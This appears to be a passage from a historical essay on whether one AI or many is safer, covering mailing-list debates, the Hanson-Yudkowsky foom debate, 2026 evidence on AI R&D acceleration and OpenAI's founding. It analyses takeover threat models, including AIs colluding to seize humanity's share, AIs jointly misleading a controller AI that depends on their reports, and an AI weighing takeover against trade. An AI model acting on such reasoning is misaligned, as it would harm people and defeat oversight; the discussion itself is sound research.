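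He would have said that building a Friendly AI is the hard kind of task, and that may be right. But the calculation also assumes that the two copies of each part fail independently, and Waser worried about a fault that they share. Merging the two messengers doesn't help if both have learned the same wrong road. Merging can even spread a fault from one AI to the others. If one of four separate AIs changes its goals, the other three still have the old goals to compare with the new, but a merged AI that changes its goals throughout has none of the old ones left for comparison.

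Merging also works best when the failure is obvious. A runner whose left knee has given out knows to rely on the right one. If two copies of a goal system disagree about what is good for humanity, neither is visibly broken, and there is no majority to settle the disagreement. That is a reason to have at least three copies and to keep them from editing one another.

A programmer could put all this inside a single AI, with several separate goal systems that have to agree. Waser anticipated this, knowing that Yudkowsky saw no real distinction between several AIs in close contact and one AI with partitions. He replied that an AI with enough partitions should count as several AIs, and that one with too few needed more. They were partly arguing about what counts as one AI. The practical question for a designer is how much the parts share, whether the result is one AI or four.

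Yudkowsky did not address the case of the mistaken improvement. He wrote that he was busy with complicated work and "getting more and more nervous about time". He told Waser that outsiders' advice to a specialist should be expected to fail at least 95% of the time, and that if he said he had already thought of something, he had. This was an unfortunate answer to a warning about single points of failure, because the plan for a Friendly AI rested heavily on his judgment and he was telling a critic that outside checks on it would rarely find anything.

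### Paperclips, staples and the people left out

Most of the letter to Drexler concerned AIs that had never been Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs of about equal strength, one that cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. He called them "thermostat AIs" because each works out what it wants by a very simple rule with no human morality in it. Fighting would leave both worse off, so they might agree to divide the solar system. But both would do even better if they also divided whatever people were using.

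Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the available resources and humanity has the other 10%. If the AIs split humanity's 10%, each would have 50%. They have reason to keep the peace with each other because they are equally strong. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI has no such reason to keep the peace with anyone far weaker.

Yudkowsky thought this was easy to miss because humans would behave differently. When people make a law to live together in peace, they tend to extend it to others, though often slowly, as the history of the vote shows. He attributed this to evolution. Dealing fairly often benefited our ancestors, and they evolved a sense of honour and reciprocity that now operates whether or not it benefits us. He compared it to the taste for sugar and fat, which evolved when calories were scarce and persists now that they are plentiful. An AI that calculates each bargain afresh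 would have no such instinct. It would work out a "fair" division between paperclips and staples and see nothing wrong with it.

Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way about revenge in *Creating Friendly AI*. A person who is punched on the nose immediately wants to hit back. A young AI would first wonder why a fist had struck its nose, and would probably decide to stand somewhere else next time. It might eventually work out that hitting back deters future punches, but he held that retaliation would then be "just another subgoal", which the AI would drop whenever it stopped being useful. Such an AI would presumably also keep its promises only while doing so was useful.

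He concluded that getting AIs to treat people humanely is pretty much the same problem "whether N=1000 or N=1". To humans, the paperclip AI and the staple AI might look much like one AI with both goals. He argued that having many parties can bring out fairness in people only because people are already capable of it. He expected that any way to make a group of AIs humane would have a counterpart for a single AI. Critics of later multi-AI designs have raised a similar objection under the name of collusion.

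The weakest step in this argument is Yudkowsky's claim that if people somehow had a serious threat to hold over both AIs, they could hold the same threat over a single AI that wanted paperclips and staples. People facing two rival AIs could also offer to help one against the other, which they can't do with a single AI. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, any two of the three parties outweigh the third, so the smallest could decide the contest, as small parties sometimes do in parliaments where nobody has a majority. This works only if people can offer something that matters to a superintelligence, and if the two AIs don't agree to leave them out. Yudkowsky expected the AIs to make that agreement, and the further they are above human ability, the more likely he is to be right.

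The letter and Waser's story start from different assumptions, so both can be correct. Waser asked how four AIs, all assumed to have good values, could catch one another's mistakes. Yudkowsky showed that if none of the AIs had good values, adding more of them would not supply any. Neither dealt with the case in between, in which a few of the AIs care about people and the rest don't, though Yudkowsky had argued about a similar case a few months earlier.

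### A lottery ticket under a hat

In January 2004 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, suggested dispersing AIs widely through space. He thought it might be significantly easier to build an AI with a 20% chance of being Friendly, or even a 1% chance, than one with a 99.99% chance. If so, building many AIs could make up for the low odds of each. Twenty AIs with a 20% chance each would give a 99% chance that at least one was Friendly, and about 460 AIs with a 1% chance each would do the same.

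Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, made fun of this with a story about a man who buys a lottery ticket and feels he has about a 20% chance of winning. He puts the ticket under a hat and plans to lift the hat once the winning number is known. If he hasn't won, he will put the hat back and lift it again. He calculates that with a 20% chance each time, twenty tries make him 99% certain to win.

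The man is mistaken because the ticket is the same every time, and Yudkowsky made the same point about the AIs. If a programmer's best design falls short, he wrote, a million copies of it "don't have independent chances of success". Suppose the 20% is a programmer's estimate of the chance that a theory of Friendliness is correct. If the theory is wrong, every AI built on it fails, so building a million AIs instead of one leaves the chance of success at 20%. This is the strongest point in his reply, and it applies to Waser's four AIs if they all come from one design. It applies much less to AIs that different people build on different theories.

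He also denied that a 1% chance would be easier to achieve. He thought a programmer must already have solved 99% of the problem to have even that chance, and that nobody sets out to build a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine. This argument is less convincing. A programmer who has done all the work but cannot tell whether the theory is sound is in the position Goertzel described, even if a mind that is nearly right may well be useless or dangerous.

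Yudkowsky's remaining objections were to the numbers. He argued that correctly calculating that a badly built program had a 1% chance of being Friendly would take far more skill than building one that was almost certain to be Friendly. People who cannot calculate a probability make one up, and research on judgment shows that such guesses are poor. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, he wrote, the answer falls outside it 30% to 60% of the time instead of 2%. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own estimates. He had earlier put his plan's chance of success between 10% and 70%, and he showed no calculation for the 95% he quoted to Waser that May.

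He did not address a further difficulty. If twenty AIs each have a 20% chance of being Friendly, about sixteen will not be. Goertzel's plan therefore makes the danger in the multiplication claim nearly certain. It relies on distance to protect the good AIs, and any people near them, from the bad ones, but an AI that can travel to a distant star can probably travel on to the next.

The following month, Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) set out what he saw as the two strong options for the future, each centred on a single AI. In one, which he called "AI Buddha", people create an AI that values happiness, growth and choice, and let it improve itself without limit. In the other, "AI Big Brother", an AI dictator built for stability keeps the peace and stops anyone from developing dangerous technology. Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha and wanted much more research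 with simpler AIs first. Although he had earlier proposed scattering AIs through the universe, he mentioned only in passing the possibility of many different AIs, each embodying a different side of human nature.

The essay also gives a reason to take Waser's story seriously. Goertzel doubted that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would survive as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and he strongly suspected that a messy network of human values would not survive either. He had more faith in abstract principles. If he was right that goals drift, an AI that started out Friendly could lose its Friendliness in small steps, each of which looked like an improvement. Other AIs that had not taken the same steps might notice. But if AIs that rewrite themselves normally drift, the others would be drifting too.

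### Who would check the builders

On the same day that Yudkowsky wrote to Drexler, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003), which focused less on how many AIs there would be than on who would set their goals. He expected the most powerful ones to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on researchers' desktops. Whatever the researchers thought, he expected corporations to build AIs to pursue profit and governments to build them to pursue political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement and an agency with power to enforce rules could make these organisations build AIs that protected everybody.

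*Creating Friendly AI* had instead relied for safety on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard replied that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". In effect, he made the same point about people that Waser would make about machines a year later. If one project's judgment decides the future, that judgment is a single point of failure, and a regulator with different interests provides a second opinion.

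Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied within hours that few people want to destroy the world. "The problem is people doing it by accident," he wrote, not conflicts of interest. He argued that anyone who understood minds well enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and he doubted that such a person would use the skill for something as petty as profit. Everybody else would fail to get what they asked for, and people fighting over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought regulators could not help either, because he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood enough to have written them.

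This is a strong argument against a regulator who checks only whose values go in, but a weak one against one who checks whether they go in correctly. Safety rules often exist to prevent accidents. Hibbard pointed out the next day that government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and said he had never claimed that doing the same for AI would be simple. Developers today can strongly influence a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it, so both Hibbard's greedy owner and Yudkowsky's careless one remain possible.

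Goertzel, who also took part in the dispute, thought the key difference was over how quickly AI would improve. He thought gradual improvement would leave time for regulation and peer review, but explosive self-improvement by a single system would not. Yudkowsky had similarly said that he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics" if AIs were not capable of rapid self-improvement. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. On May 26, in the fullest statement of his case, he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, another figure that was not based on a calculation.

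He also answered the objection that rules would slow down careful projects and let a reckless one win. He argued that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could fund a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He admitted that it was "a disturbing problem" that some countries might not regulate at all, but he hoped that democracies would develop AI first because they were richer.

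Critics on the list had also asked how human regulators could understand designs by AIs smarter than they were. Hibbard replied that once people had safe AIs, they could trust them to design others and to "verify the safety of each other's designs". An AI that wanted people to be happy might even ask for a review by another safe AI of independent design. That independence addresses the problem of shared faults, which Yudkowsky would later point out to Goertzel. But the regulators would still have to certify the first safe AIs without that help, and they would need at least two really different designs.

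By the end of the month, Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for ordinary people and said the argument reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Neither had much of an answer to the other's worst case. A legislature can be confidently wrong about a technical question, but so can a small group that answers to nobody, and fewer people are in a position to stop the group.

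### One AI with power to delete the others

In May 2008 Stuart Armstrong, a list member, proposed an arrangement that used both one AI and many. In *Slow-fast singularity* (Armstrong 2008), he worried about a period in which AIs are already above human level and improving slowly, but any of them might suddenly take off. Companies and governments would be competing through their AIs throughout. The AIs that gathered the most power would also be the most likely to increase their intelligence, and Armstrong thought a fully Friendly AI would do worse in this contest because of its scruples. The AI that took off would therefore probably not be fully Friendly. If that is right, competition among many AIs favours less Friendly ones as well as adding chances of disaster.

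He considered regulating AIs as the law regulates corporations, but rejected the idea because designers would follow only the letter of the rules and rich companies would bend them. He also considered having governments lease out AIs with a fixed moral code. He thought that would be better within one country, but governments also compete, and those that regulated least would gain the most.

He himself proposed a single controller AI, set up under a stronger United Nations, with a much narrower job than the Sysop's. Its only powers would be to delete any other AI entirely and to suggest bringing it back with changes. Every other AI would have built-in commands to accept deletion, leave the controller's hardware alone, and hand over any data it asked for. These commands would also require each AI to check with the controller after growing past a set level of intelligence, and before doing anything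 that would kill or irreversibly harm people. Otherwise, the other AIs could compete as they liked.

Armstrong expected the controller to be less intelligent than many of the AIs it supervised, so the last command required them to analyse one another's behaviour at the controller's request. The controller would therefore depend on their analyses to understand what they were doing. If several of them misled it in the same way, by agreement or because they shared a blind spot, it would delete the wrong AI or none. An AI that had lost the command to accept deletion would also be the one that most needed deleting, and the controller had no other way to stop it.

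Armstrong said the proposal surely had many holes. The main problems he saw were designing the controller, getting governments to accept it and keeping people from constantly tinkering with it. He thought solving these would be easier than making every competing AI fully Friendly. All three problems would affect the controller, which no other machine would oversee.

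## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, 2008: whether one project could pull ahead

Armstrong assumed that one of many competing AIs might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. Six months later, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing over whether that could happen. They debated in long posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

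People on the mailing lists had mostly argued about whether one AI or many would be better, but Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which the world would get. Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give a single project or machine the option of becoming a singleton, and he stressed that the term described the technology and was "not a moral stance". Hanson said it wasn't obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose what sort to have. The forecast still matters to the older dispute, because nobody can choose a world of many AIs if one will soon outclass the rest whatever anyone does.

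### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

On November 12, 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a pitch from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and continue improving until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

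Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw how powerful computers could be years before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without coming to dominate the computer industry.

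Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret cuts itself off from that community. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

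Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back into themselves strongly enough. A better text editor helps an engineer a little, but the engineer still thinks at the same speed. When an AI improves its own design, it is the engineer, so the engineer gets better too. This weakens the comparison, because Engelbart's failure is better evidence about helping human researchers than about replacing them. Hanson's point about small insights still applies, since an AI working alone would have to find thousands of them itself.

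Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor beats the rest. Leads grow when early wins bring more resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms buy parts from one another, follow shared standards, own shares in one another or learn one another's secrets. With more competitors, Hanson wrote, the best one beats the second best by less but the average by more. So extra developers would make the leader more likely to have a close rival, but would leave the typical developer further behind.

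Hanson expected small leads, based on history. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did far less to eliminate their competitors. He thought this was mainly because information had become much easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and suggested more, so the two broadly agreed on what to measure. But neither measured it, and they could draw opposite conclusions from the same list.

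### A cliff in the technology

By December, Yudkowsky had grown tired of arguing about reasons before anyone had agreed on what he was claiming, so he listed his positions without defending them in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He held that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than a human brain, so a small group of programmers could supply enough to get it started. He thought it would become able to keep improving itself, probably well before it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. Its capability would then rise steeply to near the limits of its hardware.

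Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast because computers are fast. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he called the whole range "a narrow window". But his argument did not require a one-week takeoff, and he wrote that two years would be enough.

Yudkowsky thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build the AI. It would alter itself haphazardly, and its values might drift until it became clever enough to keep them from ever changing again. He also thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture came from a few deep insights. Hanson listed this as a condition for large leads, so much of their disagreement was about whether intelligence depends on a few big ideas or many small ones.

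Hanson replied in the comments that a two-year takeoff might give the world a year to destroy the AI, if people noticed it after the first year. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Other readers argued over whether Google leaked, and one thought its secrets got out but not its source code.

The two had already disagreed about how such a race would affect the people in it. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that people can present any new technology as a war that one side must win, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. His example was brain emulation, or uploading, the largest disruption he could foresee. He hoped that firms selling emulations would seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another. He also observed that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being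 first.

Yudkowsky answered with three kinds of technology:

- On smooth ground, nobody takes everything, even if competitors share nothing.
- On steep ground, a project that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull away, but if everyone shares, nobody dominates.
- Where there are cliffs, sharing doesn't help. One project makes the next discovery after the others have shared theirs, or leaves the arrangement while still watching what the others publish, and can then take over the world.

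Steep ground is the only case where the outcome depends on whether people cooperate, so the kind of self-fulfilling prophecy Hanson feared can occur only there. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably like that and that AI had cliffs. Hanson asked for an argument that AI was so unlike every earlier technology, and said he hadn't yet heard one. He was right to ask, because the three cases don't show which of them is real.

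Yudkowsky also described the choice facing an AI that does not care about people and has just gained a decisive lead. In his illustrative numbers, it gets 10 units of whatever it values if it trades and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. If a failed takeover left it with nothing, an attempt with more than a 1% chance of success would still be better on average than trade. Other AIs could make trade the better choice only by pushing that chance below 1%. Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky had still not defined an unfriendly AI.

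Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that, so that no programmer's politics went into it. He imagined it setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background. Hanson replied that this would still be Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would see the attempt "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered in the post "Not Taking Over the World" that if an AI can improve itself very quickly and its makers can choose its goals, it takes some work to think of a way not to take over the world. Even if that is true, it would not reassure the people Hanson had in mind, who would have good reason to stop the project before it got that far.

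### Who should hold absolute power

The debate was meant to be about forecasts, but the older disagreement soon returned. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky wrote that he found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He expected many powerful agents to waste vast resources defending themselves and to race through space burning what they found, as in Hanson's own model of colonisation. He also returned to his fear of a sadist torturing captive minds beyond the reach of rescuers, this time in a private star system. Even if his forecast was wrong and no AI could pull ahead, he would still want a singleton, which uploaded humans would create by setting up a common operating system under majority control.

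Several readers feared the proposed remedy more than the danger it was meant to prevent. One, called Chris, feared any government with absolute power, whoever controlled it. Chris expected that a tyrant would eventually seize power and, with control of matter and AI, leave little hope of freedom ever returning. Chris preferred competing powers, even if many casualties resulted, because there might then be at least some periods without a single ruler.

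Yudkowsky repeated his view that being corrupted by power is a human trait, but admitted that trusting the humans who set up the AI was not simple. This reply does not refute Chris's objection, because the objection also covered people capturing the system, and an incorruptible machine serving a corrupt owner would be worse than a corruptible one.

Another reader, Russell, proposed that neighbours could keep the sadist in check without a singleton. A hundred of them could aim weapons powered by whole stars at the torturer and demand that it stop. Shulman objected that punishing others takes resources, and that agents which had evolved only to spread would not bother. Russell answered that the neighbours could share out some of the torturer's property. Yudkowsky asked how they would know about the torture, since nobody outside a star system could see suffering inside it. Russell replied that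 a healthy society could require everyone to account roughly for what they did with their resources, and that building a prison for torture would need subcontractors and leave traces.

By then Russell's neighbours needed inspectors, a shared rule and a reliable willingness to enforce it. Shulman pointed out that a moral code with provisions for its own defence is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Russell replied that in that case humanity was already living in one, and nobody would mind keeping it. They were close to agreeing about institutions but disagreed about the word "singleton". Chris feared a ruler nobody could remove, and a system of mutual inspection among a hundred neighbours would at least fail only if many of them turned bad together.

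Shulman also argued for a singleton on the grounds that it could later dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists. That is a good reason to delay irreversible expansion, but the argument holds only if the singleton would still be willing to give up its power once people had reason to want that.

### Law before values

In 2009 Hanson argued that, instead of seeking a single AI with the right values, people should choose robots the way they would choose a country if they had to move. They would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they need and not worry much about robbery or murder, rather than survey its inhabitants' values. Hanson had attended a workshop where most of the two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have good values, and he thought they had missed this larger point.

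While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wanted them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, so that people could profit from working with them. Once robots are far more capable, he thought, humans will have little to sell and will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, and will need the robots to respect their property. If humans owned just 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would have ten times the present economy to live on. He expected humanity to end up comfortable but no longer central.

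In this argument, having many AIs protects humans in a different way from Waser's four voting AIs. None of the AIs has to be good or care about humans. Each needs only a legal order that protects it from the others, and the same order also protects humans.

Law also has the advantage that outsiders can check whether it was followed. With some effort, an inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but has no hope of finding out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by everybody's values. Judging that would be harder still for an AI cleverer than its inspectors, so nearly everyone would have to take its makers' word for its values.

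The main difficulty is explaining why AIs would keep applying the law to protect humans once they no longer needed them. Hanson's hope depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. If they do, taking human property would weaken a rule that every robot relies on. But a law can protect some owners and not others. Colonial courts often enforced contracts among settlers while the settlers took indigenous people's land, and this did not make the settlers lose confidence in their own land titles. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple AIs could easily tell humans from AIs, and they would likewise protect each other's property but not humans'.

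Humans would be safer if their property were hard to separate from that of the AIs. If people and AIs owned companies jointly, held shares through the same funds and were on both sides of many contracts, seizing the humans' share would harm many AIs. Hanson had listed cross-ownership and interdependence among the things that keep leads small, and they might also protect the weak. That protection would decline as AIs came to trade mostly with one another, and it would require somebody to enforce the law against the strongest AI.

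So the case for law depends on whether one AI could quickly overpower everyone else. If it could, the law would be whatever that AI enforced, and only its values would matter. If society as a whole stays stronger than any single AI, rules that everyone can check may be worth more than an AI's values, which almost nobody can check.

### Why the shape of growth matters

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. That depends more on how their lead changes as all the competitors grow than on how large the lead is.

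Suppose a project's capability x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = rx for some constant r. Then x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting level. If a leader starts at 1.1 and a rival starts at 1.0, both are multiplied by the same factor, so the leader stays exactly 10% ahead. Yudkowsky had written that on steep ground one participant would dominate through "compound interest", but compounding alone doesn't widen a percentage lead if everyone earns the same rate.

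Now suppose a more capable AI is also a better AI researcher, so the growth rate rises with capability. The simplest version is dx/dt = rx². Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = rt, so x = x₀/(1 − rx₀t). With r = 1, the same two projects develop as follows.

| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's multiple of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
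| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Just after t = 0.9, the formula gives the leader infinite capability. Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, but the lead could already be decisive. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later made the same point about economies of scale, arguing that if a competitor with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, the gap widens every year.

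In the second model, the rival always reaches a given level 0.09 time units after the leader. The leader's level is 10% higher than the rival's at the beginning and eleven times as high near the end, because it rises much more during the same delay. Yudkowsky's most extreme example works the same way. He imagined a state that gets working copies of human researchers on a chip one day before anyone else and soon runs them at a hundred thousand times human speed. At that speed, they can do more than 270 years of thinking in a day.

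The table also shows how Hanson and Yudkowsky could reasonably disagree about the same world. Halfway through, the lead has grown only from 10% to 22%, and the world still looks like Hanson's economy of close competitors. Miller suggested at the time that the two might be describing different periods, with Hanson right about the years before an intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky right about the explosion itself.

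But fast growth does not by itself produce one winner. Suppose the projects buy one another's products and copy one another's methods, so that each benefits from their combined capability, X. Then dx/dt = rXx for each project. At any moment both grow at the same proportional rate, rX, so the leader stays 10% ahead. Adding the projects together gives dX/dt = rX², so the total explodes as before. Hanson could therefore accept an explosion and still deny that one project would win, whereas Yudkowsky's argument required the feedback to stay inside a single project.

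### Where the premise stands in late 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

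The effect on individual researchers must be larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must triple to double total growth. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settled on a very uncertain estimate of about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelve.

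Engelbart's team never got anything like this from its tools, so Hanson's best historical example is now much weaker. But people still do part of the work. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

A single doubling of the growth rate doesn't show which equation applies, because it could be one step up to a faster exponential or the start of a curve that keeps steepening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents any large gain from extra labour, but such a shortage could still arise later, and Davidson called an intelligence explosion "far from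 inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), was gloomier and emphasised that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

Growth of this kind supports Yudkowsky's forecast only if it stays within one company, and the evidence on that is mixed. At least two companies are at the frontier. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observed that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue, which is evidence against a first mover that nobody can catch, although revenue is a rough guide to capability. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included every developer's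 models in its benchmark analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR offered more ordinary explanations for the difference than a growing Anthropic lead, such as earlier Anthropic scores that understated what the models could do.

Anthropic's redactions can support either side. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid revealing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals could use what it knows, as Hanson would expect. But Hanson's argument also depends on that knowledge reaching rivals, and Anthropic is withholding it.

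AI companies are also keeping some of their models internal. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. They would do this for safety, but the result would be much like UberTool, with two firms using their best tools to build better ones while selling weaker ones to everybody else.

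Two such firms would still be a multipolar outcome, and each might restrain the other, but people outside them would be in a worse position. If outsiders' access stays a fixed number of months behind, doubling the pace of progress would turn a 20% gap into a 44% one, because gains compound. The same applies to users of open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. Anyone using a public AI to check a company's internal one would therefore be relying on the weaker system.

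Outsiders may also learn of a change late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The public read this in November, almost four months later. That delay would take up about a sixth of a two-year takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described.

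## The founding of OpenAI, 2014 to 2019: plurality as a company's purpose

In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the question of one AI or many to a general audience. Like Hanson and Yudkowsky, he asked whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. He called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would let its holder dominate the world completely.

Bostrom thought the answer depended on whether takeoff would be shorter than the leading project's head start over the next one. In past technology races, that head start was typically between a few months and a few years. A project with a one-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival started, whereas many projects would go through a thirty-year takeoff at the same time. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff more likely than a slow one. He also expected the winner to use its advantage,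 even though the United States did not conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Its leaders faced doubts, costs and disagreements that might restrain an AI much less.

One chapter deals with a world of many AIs, and it is mostly gloomy. Bostrom expected wages to collapse, because anyone with the hardware could copy a digital worker. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Owners will keep adding copies until the work pays only $1, for humans as well as copies. Bostrom compared people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Like Hanson, though, he thought people who owned capital could still live well.

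The digital workers might fare worse. Competition would favour the minds that did the most work for the least money, and Bostrom saw no reason to expect those minds to be happy, or even conscious. He also doubted that a multipolar outcome would last. A later breakthrough could give one power a decisive advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty, and either could produce a singleton.

The book did much to make a single superintelligence the standard picture. Most of its advice on safety concerns how to control one machine, which is a reasonable place to start if a world of many AIs may end in a singleton anyway. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, had both read the book and both met Bostrom in 2015, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence.

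### "We think probably many is good"

Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. In June Altman proposed to build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

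From the beginning, "distributed" described AI's users more than its developers. Altman wanted many people to use AI, but he wanted one organisation to build it before anyone else. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

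OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The Verge reported, while covering the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that Musk had largely drafted the mission. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the launch, includes a copy of the announcement that says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

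Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether they would be empowering a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

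This is the checking claim, with the good intentions coming from human users. Waser's four AIs on the SL4 list all needed good values of their own, whereas Altman's only have to obey their users, most of whom are decent. But the argument fails if the AIs don't do what their users want, or if one attacker can do irreparable damage before the decent majority responds. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities", a condition Yudkowsky had doubted in 2008.

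### Alexander's reply

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which begins with a story set in the 1920s. People fear that one country will monopolise nuclear weapons, so physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford. A mistake in building the bomb destroys half the world. They send instructions to every household, and within a week builders' mistakes have destroyed both halves.

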